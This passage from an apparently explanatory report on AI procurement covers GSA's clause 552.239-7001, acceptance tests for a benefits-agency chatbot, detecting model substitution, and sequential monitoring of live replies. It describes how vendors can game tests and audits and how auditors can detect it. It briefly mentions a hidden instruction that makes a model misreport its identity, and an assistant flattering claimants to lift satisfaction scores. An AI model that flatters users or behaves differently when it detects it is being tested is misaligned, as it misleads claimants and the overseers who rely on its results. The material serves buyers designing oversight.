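Rejection for a single fault makes little sense either. If a contract simply required "truthful" replies, one false reply could justify rejection, and every assistant would fail. Under the agency's clause, a few wrong replies are not a breach. The vendor has to cure the error rate, and correcting the listed replies one by one may leave that rate almost unchanged.

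Vendors' standard terms often treat a product as accepted once the buyer has used it, or stayed silent, for a set number of days. That period could end before the agency finishes marking, since its two judges need about 33 hours between them to mark 1,000 replies, not counting time spent on disputed verdicts. The agency's contract should therefore say that only a signed statement counts as acceptance.

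### The federal clause of March 2026

The largest recent attempt to write AI testing into contracts is clause 552.239-7001 from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the US government use. GSA published two drafts in 2026 before adopting the clause. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), allowed the government to run automated assessments of a system "at any time using its own benchmarks". These could cover truthfulness, bias, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chose.

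Several terms in the draft would have made gaming harder. The government would test the system as configured for its own users, so a vendor could not submit a special version. The contractor would have to supply tools for running the benchmarks automatically. The government would not have to disclose its questions or methods, and it could decide whether to share the results.

The draft also classed the benchmarks as government data, which contractors could not use to train or improve a model. Contractors had to limit human review of such data and log any access. A vendor whose engineers studied the test prompts and trained on them would therefore break the contract. The prompts would still reach the vendor's computers as readable text, so the protection was legal rather than technical. The parties to an individual order could also revise the paragraph containing the ban on training, though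 not the one on testing.

The clause overrode any conflicting commercial terms, so a licence that forbade testing, like the one the law school found, could not have stopped the government from running tests.

Before withdrawing a model, the contractor had to make a "reasonable effort" to give the government access to it and its successor at the same time. The minimum overlap was 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy the structure of GSA's clause, because notice of a model's withdrawal is of limited use without a chance to test its replacement.

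However, the March draft gave the government a right to test without setting an error rate, sample size or pass mark. If the government was dissatisfied, it could suspend the system until the contractor had dealt with the problem. If it ended the contract because the system broke the draft's principles of truthfulness and neutrality, the contractor owed "reasonable decommissioning costs", with no upper limit.

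### Where the two principles came from

Those principles come from Executive Order 14319, signed in July 2025, which required agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets policy for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on how to apply the order. According to the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, the memorandum requires agencies to address compliance with the principles in their contracts.

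GSA took its wording almost directly from the order. A system "must be truthful" when users ask for facts or analysis, must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and must be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool". But the March draft left out the order's exemption for partisan judgments that the user asks for, and its provision that the vendor pays decommissioning costs only after a reasonable period to cure.

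### The June revision and the final clause

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June and invited comments until 3 August, citing the complexity of the issue in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The new draft applied only to large language models. In *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) note that the draft kept unannounced tests but required the government to reveal its benchmarks if the government cited biased AI as the reason for an adverse action.

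Contractors also gained protection from decommissioning costs, which they would owe only if they received specific written notice and then failed to remedy the problem. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, add that the government had to explain its reasons for ending a contract well enough for the contractor to understand them and take remedial action. The government could still test or suspend a system without meeting these requirements, which applied only when it ended a contract or claimed costs.

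The clause is now in force. GSA issued it in late September 2026 as a class deviation, a departure from its normal regulations that it can use before formal rulemaking. The official text is in memorandum RGO-2026-01. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Officers may also add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to include it in its main catalogue of government-wide contracts on 6 November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. Formal rulemaking, with another round of comments, is still to come.

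| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | Contractor must ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure for it |
| Neutrality | System must be neutral and nonpartisan | The same, with a list of forbidden methods | Most of the wording removed, but tests for "unsolicited ideological content" remain |
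| Testing | Government's own benchmarks, at any time | The same | Government keeps the right to run automated assessments |
| Suspension | Until the contractor resolves the problem | The same | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | No cap | Only after notice and a failure to remedy, with a cap for each contract | Cap of 25% of the affected order |
| New model | Reasonable effort to give 30 or 15 days' access | 30 days' notice, with access to the successor | Notice, with access to the successor |

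The change to "reasonable efforts" replaces a requirement about what the model says with one about how the contractor designs, trains and configures it. The June draft's requirement was behavioural, although impossible to meet. Under the final wording, a contractor whose model often gives false answers may still comply if the contractor tried hard enough, and a bad test result is only evidence about that effort. The government still has a powerful remedy because it can suspend the model whenever it likes. But the clause does not provide an acceptance test, so an agency that wants one has to add its own measure and pass mark to the order.

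### The objections and the government's case

The March draft drew heavy criticism from industry, and many companies still objected to the June draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the critics. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents federal contractors, argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that no available language model can be truthful in all circumstances, so an absolute duty would make contractors liable for a basic limitation of the technology. It asked for "commercially reasonable efforts" instead, and GSA's final wording is close to that.

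The coalition was right about the absolute duty, but a duty of effort was not the only alternative. GSA could have required that no more than a stated percentage of replies to a specified kind of question contain false statements. One percentage would not suit every agency, but the clause could have left a blank for each contracting officer to fill in, as the June draft did for the cap on costs.

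Neutrality is harder to measure. The coalition called the standard subjective and asked for testable criteria or an established evaluation framework. GSA could test part of the standard by sending the model 500 pairs of requests that differ only in the political party named, then counting the pairs in which it helped with one request and refused the other. This would detect unequal refusals, but not a slanted choice of facts. The final clause avoids some of the difficulty by dropping most of the neutrality wording. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that "ideological content" could still mean very different things to different people.

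The Business Software Alliance made the fullest case against undisclosed benchmarks, arguing that contractors cannot build a product to a specification they have not seen and that different agencies may reach inconsistent verdicts. It asked GSA to use widely accepted public tests, give advance notice and limit how often it tests. It also said many contractors cannot yet supply the automated testing tools.

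GSA's strongest argument for secrecy is the record of public benchmarks, which vendors can train toward. Advance notice would also let a vendor switch to a more careful configuration for the test. These arguments justify hiding the questions, as the benefits agency does, but not leaving the standard undefined. A vendor facing GSA's tests doesn't know what officials will ask about ideology or what they will count as a failure. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Will that the final wording still leaves officials some room to put political pressure on a vendor, though less than the earlier drafts did.

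The request to limit testing has a statistical basis too. If GSA tested a good model every month, using a test that such a model fails 5% of the time by chance, the model would have a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year. If GSA acted only when the model also failed a second test on fresh questions, the chance of wrongly acting against it that year would fall to about 3%. A buyer can therefore test often, provided it confirms a failure before penalising the vendor.

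Many contractors also build on another company's model, and the coalition said these contractors cannot control the model's neutrality or get 30 days' warning of changes to it. The benefits agency's vendor may be in the same position. It can still choose which model to build on and check every reply before a claimant sees it, so the agency can fairly hold it to an error rate. To avoid unexpected changes, the vendor should use a fixed version of the model and negotiate notice with its supplier. If it can get neither, its product may change without warning, and the agency should know that before it buys.

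### Telling a vendor what failed

A right to cure is of little use if the vendor does not know what went wrong. But a vendor that receives the exact questions it failed can fix those answers without fixing anything else. Suppose the assistant gets 28 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the evaluator gives all 28 to the vendor, which stores the correct answers. The assistant would now make few or no errors on the same 1,000 questions, while claimants would still get wrong answers to about 2.8% of theirs. On 1,000 fresh questions, the assistant would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of making 12 or fewer errors.

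Using fresh questions for the retest therefore removes most of the danger of revealing the old ones. An agency could reveal all its retired official questions before the retest, and the vendor would gain little except what it learned about benefits. GSA has a harder problem because it buys for the whole government and would want to use the same benchmark on many vendors, so each disclosure could help all of them.

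A buyer can describe the kinds of failure to the vendor and attach a few sample cases, which it then retires from the test. For a benefits assistant, the buyer might report that 12 of 28 errors concerned people who had recently moved in with a partner, and that in nine of those the assistant had used the rules for single claimants, with three examples attached. An honest engineer could find the cause from that description, and the repair would help every claimant in the same situation. If a buyer with 5,000 test prompts gave ten samples to each of 20 vendors in a year, it would have to replace at most 200 prompts, or 4%.

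Keeping some failures back also helps the evaluator judge the repair. Suppose the vendor sees ten of the 28 failed questions, and the evaluator asks all 28 again after the repair. If the assistant gets the ten right but still fails most of the other 18, the vendor has probably fixed only the examples it saw. If the assistant also gets most of the 18 right, the repair has probably fixed the underlying cause, though a few replies may have improved by chance. This comparison should not count toward the result, which depends on the fresh questions.

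Under this arrangement, the vendor cannot dispute a verdict on a reply it has not seen, so an independent reviewer has to check the failed replies on its behalf.

The number of attempts a vendor gets to cure a failure matters more than the length of the cure period, because a vendor with unlimited attempts could retake the test until it passed by luck. The coalition complained that GSA's June draft did not define a failure to remedy or set a deadline, and suggested 30 or 60 days. Either would be reasonable for changing an assistant's instructions or search index, though retraining a model could take longer.

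### An acceptance schedule for the benefits assistant

The agency can avoid much of the law on rejection and revocation by testing before it commits. Each bidder signs the schedule below as part of its bid, so the test that selects the winner is also the acceptance test.

| Time | What happens | What the agency pays |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Bidders freeze their assistants, and the evaluator asks the official questions | Nothing to bidders |
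| Weeks 2 to 4 | Judges mark the replies, and others check the marking | Nothing to bidders |
| Weeks 5 to 8 | Bidders that failed repair their assistants | Nothing to bidders |
| Weeks 9 to 12 | The evaluator retests the repaired assistants on fresh questions | Nothing to bidders |
| Week 13 | The agency chooses among the assistants that passed, and the winner installs the tested version | Nothing yet |
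| The next two months | The assistant answers about 10,000 messages on trial | 75% of each monthly invoice |
| End of the trial | The agency accepts or refuses in writing | On acceptance, the remaining 25% and the set-up fee |

The terms would be:

1. The evaluator that the agency drew by lot tests every assistant through a test copy of the claimants' web page.
2. Before the test, each bidder files a record of its model version, instructions, documents, tools, filters and settings. If another company supplies the model, the record names a fixed version.
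3. An assistant passes if it gives at most 11 wrong replies to 1,000 questions, and no answer to at most 36 of every 1,000 answerable ones. An annex sets the pass marks for each claimant group. The bidder must also repair any serious error that the separate set of difficult questions reveals.
4. A bidder that fails has 28 days to repair its assistant and may take one retest, on 1,000 fresh questions with the same pass marks. There is no third attempt.
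5. After a failure, the bidder receives its totals, a description of each kind of failure and ten sample cases. When all retests are over, it receives the rest, except the questions about ending a claim and anything that could identify a claimant.
6. Judges from a second evaluator re-mark every failed reply, mixed with 200 accepted ones, without knowing which are which. The independent reviewer settles any disagreement within five working days, and the evaluator corrects the error rate in both directions.
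7. The winner installs the version that passed. The evaluator compares it with the filed record before the trial starts.
8. At the end of the trial, the agency accepts unless the version has changed without permission, a serious error remains unrepaired, or the evaluator finds at least 29 wrong replies in a random 1,000 from the trial. Only a signed statement counts as acceptance.
9. If the agency refuses, it keeps the withheld money and the vendor removes the assistant at its own expense.
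10. After acceptance, the vendor gives the agency 30 days' access to any new version before switching. The old version stays in service until the new one has passed a fresh test.

The pass marks in item 3 are stricter than the 2% and 5% limits because they allow for chance and for two attempts. The limit in item 8 is looser because the assistant has already passed once. At that stage, the agency refuses only if it has strong evidence that the true error rate is above 2%.

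The amount withheld has to matter to the vendor. Suppose the set-up fee is £200,000 and the monthly charge is £20,000. Withholding a quarter of two invoices would put only £10,000 at risk, which a vendor might be willing to lose. Withholding the set-up fee as well raises the sum to £210,000. A small company may struggle to wait five months for that money, so the agency could pay part of the fee on installation if the vendor provides a bank guarantee. The agency should not pay a bonus for beating the pass mark, because that would draw effort away from qualities that nobody measures.

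GSA's minimum of 15 days for a minor version would be too short here, since marking and checking take about three weeks. It would also let the vendor decide which changes are minor. Item 10 therefore covers every change of model, instructions, tools, filters or settings. The vendor may still update the benefit rules in the assistant's documents on the day they change, because a 30-day wait would leave the assistant giving outdated answers.

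If no bidder passes, the agency keeps its present service and buys nothing. Officials who have promised a launch date may want to lower the pass mark instead. The schedule should allow a waiver only if a senior official signs it, gives reasons and publishes it with the test result.

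## Checking the system after acceptance

An acceptance test measures one version of the assistant on one set of questions. Afterwards the vendor may update the model, replace it with a cheaper one or cut the computing time behind each reply. Claimants' questions change too, so the error rate can rise without any change to the assistant if a reform brings more questions on a topic it handles badly. The agency therefore has to check both whether it is still getting the version it tested and how often the assistant now misleads claimants.

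### Comparing new replies with old ones

The agency can first check the vendor's version records, but it can't confirm that they are true if the model runs on the vendor's servers. It can also look for signs of a change in the model's replies. Comparing replies word for word doesn't work, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to their own copies of two open models and to commercial services that offered the same models, and the replies never matched exactly.

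Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole sets of replies instead. For the agency, their test would run as follows:

1. At acceptance, the evaluator sends 25 prompts ten times each and stores the 250 replies.
2. Later, it sends the same prompts again and collects 250 new replies.
3. For each prompt, it takes pairs of replies and counts the positions at which both have the same token. It averages this count for pairs of old replies, pairs of new replies, and pairs with one of each.
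4. It adds the first two averages and subtracts twice the third. If old replies share 12 tokens on average, new ones share 12 and mixed pairs share 10, the distance is 12 + 12 − 20 = 4.
5. It shuffles the old and new replies together 1,000 times and recalculates the distance each time. If the real distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the test reports a change.

The detection rate depends on what the vendor has done. A common way to cut costs is quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits so that the model runs on less hardware.

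| Change | How often the test detected it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A model from another family | Always | Gao and colleagues |
| Another model from the Llama family | About 75% of the time | Gao and colleagues |
| Quantization or a hidden watermark | 77.4% (median) | Gao and colleagues |
| Weights cut only from 32 bits to 16 | Much less often | Gao and colleagues |
| Quantization of a smaller model | Under 20% | Cai and colleagues |
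| A quantized model for one reply in five | About 5%, the false-alarm rate | Cai and colleagues |

The two studies used similar prompts but had different results for quantization of smaller models, so a buyer should not treat 77.4% as a general detection rate.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models through nine companies. It flagged 11, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One company's version of a small Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as an entirely different model would have been. (One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and states that none of the companies saw the results before publication.)

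A flagged service isn't necessarily worse. On programming problems, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Ordinary differences in the software that runs a model can also trigger the test. The benefits assistant can cause false alarms when the vendor loads new benefit rates, because its replies should then change. The agency should choose prompts about rules that have not changed, and treat a positive result as grounds for questioning the vendor rather than as proof of a breach.

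### Substitution by a vendor that expects a check

Cai and colleagues also examined how a dishonest provider could avoid detection. It could send only some messages to the cheap model, as in the last row of the table, or recognise the auditor's prompts and send those to the real model. It could also stop releasing technical data, such as token probabilities, that would reveal the change.

Other methods did no better at detecting quantization. Programs trained to recognise a model by its style were right about half the time, no better than guessing, although earlier work had reported 98% accuracy in telling different models apart. Asking the model what it was revealed its family at best, and one line of hidden instructions could make it give a false answer. Benchmark scores barely changed, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scoring 78.17% on MMLU and its quantized version 77.84%. Token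 probabilities were the most sensitive evidence, but many vendors do not release them, and the auditor needs its own copy of the model for comparison.

Newer work examines companies that resell access to other companies' models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) ran the equality test on three unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" differed detectably from the official model on two benchmarks. It warns that passing the test does not certify a service as faithful. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses the mixing problem with a method that estimates what share of replies came from a substitute.

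The agency can make its prompts harder to recognise. At acceptance, it could collect ten replies to each of 500 questions, which takes little work because nobody has to mark the replies. It could then send a different 25 of those questions each month, spread through ordinary traffic. This would hide the check fairly well but would not help if the vendor used a different model for one message in five.

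### Proving which model replied

Cryptography could prove which model produced a reply without any statistics. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype for doing this. The provider first commits to a model by publishing a fingerprint of its weights. Then, for each reply, the provider computes a zero-knowledge proof that those weights produced those tokens, without revealing the weights.

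The costs come from tests on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for any one token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives most of the figures:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Proving | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip |
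| Extra GPU time | About 72 to 94 times that of running the model normally |
| Size of the proof | 18.78 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking the proof | 17 to 21 seconds on an ordinary processor |

The proving speed depends on handling 24 requests together, which takes nearly four minutes. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports 17.41 tokens a second for a single request. This is still much faster than the only earlier proof for the same model, which took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, at 249 to 341 times the cost of running a model with only 7 billion parameters. *Sable* (2026), a rival system, has a similar proving cost to FlashProve on some models but does not yet hide the weights.

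An overhead of 72 times rules out proving every reply, but the agency could check a sample. FlashProve can prove replies after the model has given them, so the agency could pick ten saved replies at random each week and demand proofs. If the vendor had used a substitute model for one message in five, the chance that all ten replies came from the right model would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the agency would have about an 89% chance of catching the substitution in the first week. The equality test would probably have found nothing. Ten replies a week is just under 1% of the agency's traffic, so at the reported overhead the proofs would add roughly 60% to 80% to the vendor's GPU time.

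The agency would have to record the fingerprint at acceptance and also demand proofs for some of the test replies. Otherwise the vendor could publish the fingerprint of a cheap model that nobody had tested.

No buyer can rely on this yet. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, and an assistant's instructions and the benefit rules it looks up could easily exceed that. Сизов (2026) says in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it. Anthropic wrote the key security guarantees as machine-checked proofs, but Pogorelec notes that the company does not promise that the paper, the proofs and the running code all describe the same system. Until such problems are solved, a suspicious buyer would do better to have the vendor run the live service in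 a secure enclave, which slows it only slightly.

Two methods that need less computation may be ready sooner. *TOPLOC* records small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations, which another provider can check with a fraction of the original computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Jois, Kayman and Ozdemir (2026) also look for an alternative to full proofs, which they say take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters.

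Even a perfect proof would identify only the weights. The vendor could keep the same weights but shorten the model's reasoning, a saving that *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) tries to detect. The vendor could also change a filter or break the search index.

### Judging real replies

These changes matter to claimants mainly through the replies they receive, so the agency should measure those replies directly. The evaluator draws messages at random from the agency's own log after the assistant has replied, so the vendor cannot give the sampled ones special treatment. Evaluation awareness is also much less of a problem, since these conversations are real. Two judges mark each reply using the same guide they used for the acceptance test.

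A sequential test avoids both late detection and frequent false alarms because it is designed to allow a decision after every reply. If the agency instead marked 1,000 replies every quarter and applied a fixed pass mark, it would learn of a bad update months late. Running an ordinary 5% test every week and acting on the first bad result would soon produce many false alarms.

The standard version is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. The agency chooses an acceptable error rate, p₀ = 1%, and an unacceptable one, p₁ = 2%, with a 5% risk of a mistake either way. It keeps a running total that starts at zero. Each reply changes the total by the logarithm of how much likelier that result is at 2% than at 1%:

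- A wrong reply adds ln(0.02 / 0.01) = 0.693.
- A right reply subtracts 0.0102, because ln(0.98 / 0.99) = −0.0102.
- The alarm sounds when the total reaches ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94.
- At −2.94, the agency concludes that the rate is acceptable and starts again from zero.

One wrong reply therefore cancels out about 68 right ones. Five wrong replies among the first 56, or six among the first 125, would set off the alarm.

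Wald's approximation for the average length of the test divides the average final total by the average change per reply. At a true rate of 2%, that is

(0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94) / (0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.0102) ≈ 680 replies

This is slightly too low because a wrong reply usually takes the total past 2.94 rather than exactly to it. Allowing for that gives about 735. A fixed test with the same two risks would need roughly 1,600.

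| True error rate | Chance that the test ends in an alarm | Average number of replies judged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 865 |
| 1.5% | 56% | 1,300 |
| 2% | 95% | 735 |
| 5% | Nearly 100% | 130 |

If the evaluator samples 100 replies a week and each judge spends a minute on each, marking takes a little over three hours a week in total. If the share of wrong replies rose to 2%, the alarm would go off after about seven weeks on average, by which time the assistant would have given claimants about 170 wrong replies. If it jumped to 5%, the alarm would go off after about nine days. Sampling more replies would shorten both delays.

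When this test runs for years, it can be slow to detect a bad update. If the assistant has done well and the total stands at −2.5 when the vendor installs the update, the total has a long way to climb before it triggers an alarm. A variant called CUSUM avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero. With the same alarm level, it detects a 2% rate after about 570 replies on average. However, it also raises a false alarm about once in 6,300 replies from an assistant with a 1% rate, or once in a little over a year at 100 replies a week. That seems a good trade-off for continuous monitoring, provided an alarm leads to an investigation and not straight to a penalty.

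The investigation should first establish whether the assistant or the questions changed. The evaluator can update the model answers for some of the reserve questions, then put those questions to the live assistant. If it still gets about 1% wrong, the likely cause is a new mix of messages, and the vendor needs to improve the assistant on the topics that have become more common. If it now gets 2% or more wrong, something in the product has probably changed. The contract should require a repair in either case, because claimants need a correct service, but it should reserve financial penalties for changes the vendor made without permission.

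### Changes agreed in advance

Most updates are not secret, and some are improvements. The FDA had to find a way to allow them for medical software, where a manufacturer would otherwise need a new authorisation for each significant change. Since a change in the law in December 2022, it can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, issued in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts:

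- A description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- A modification protocol sets out the data, retraining method, tests and acceptance criteria for each change, and how the manufacturer will release it.
- An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

The manufacturer can then make a listed change without asking the FDA again, as long as it follows the protocol and the new version meets the criteria. A change outside the plan may need a new submission. This makes gaming harder because the manufacturer fixes the criteria before it knows how the new version will score. But the manufacturer still runs the tests itself, so the FDA depends on its records and honesty.

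The agency can have its own evaluator run the tests, and its plan might look like this:

| Change | Check before release |
|---|---|
| New benefit rates or rules in the documents | Vendor checks a short list of affected questions and releases the same day. The evaluator samples extra replies on that topic for two weeks |
| New search index, filter or instructions | 1,000 fresh questions, put to both the old and new versions |
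| New model, or a new version of the same one | The same, plus the difficult questions and the limits for each claimant group |
| New task, such as closing claims | Not covered by the plan, so it needs a new agreement |

The GSA clause's notice periods for model changes give a buyer time for such tests but no criteria for judging the results.

Asking both versions the same questions makes a comparison much more sensitive. Suppose the old version gets 10 questions wrong and the new one gets 20 wrong, including six that both got wrong. That leaves four questions that only the old version got wrong and 14 that only the new one did. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this unfavourable to the new one would occur only about 1.5% of the time.

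The plan must include comparing each new version with the contract's limits as well as with the previous version. If the vendor may release any version whose error rate is at most half a percentage point higher than the last one's, four updates could raise the rate from 1% to 3% and all pass. The plan should also cover what happens when the vendor's supplier withdraws the underlying model. If no replacement has passed by then, the agency sends messages to its advisers instead.

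### Gaming the live measures

Once payment depends on live results, the vendor has a reason to influence those too. The easiest way is to send hard questions elsewhere. Suppose an assistant answers 2% of all messages wrongly, and 8% of the hardest tenth. If it transfers that tenth to the phone queue, its error rate on the rest is 1.3%. The assistant has not improved, and the claimants with the hardest questions now have to wait in the phone queue.

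The agency can prevent this by counting messages where they enter its own web page, before the vendor's software handles them. Transferred messages then stay in the sample, and any that were answerable count as missing answers. If a tenth of all messages are answerable but transferred, that is twice the 5% limit. The evaluator should also check whether advisers receive more calls from people who have just used the assistant, because some users will give up without being formally transferred.

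Complaints are even easier to suppress. A vendor can put the complaint button at the bottom of a menu, ask for a reference number that few people have, or train the assistant to apologise so warmly that fewer people complain. Claimants who were confidently given a wrong date may not know they have reason to complain. A fall in complaints is therefore poor evidence of improvement, and the agency should not pay the vendor for it. The agency should run the complaints form itself and use complaints to find faults. It can also compare them with the random sample. If complaints halve while the judges find as many errors as before, someone has probably made complaining harder.

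An assistant can raise its satisfaction scores by telling people what they hope to hear. Later events are harder to fake. A few months after a conversation, the agency can check its records to see whether the claimant missed the deadline they had asked about or had to repay money. Other causes affect these outcomes too, so they can't replace the judges, but a rise in missed deadlines only among the assistant's users would deserve an explanation.

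The vendor should not see the running total. If it knew that the total had reached 2.5, it could switch to a more expensive model until the total fell, then switch back. The vendor can receive the marked replies each quarter, after the evaluator has finished with them, which is soon enough to learn from its mistakes. Like the evaluator's earlier report, any alarm should go to the audit office as well as the project team.
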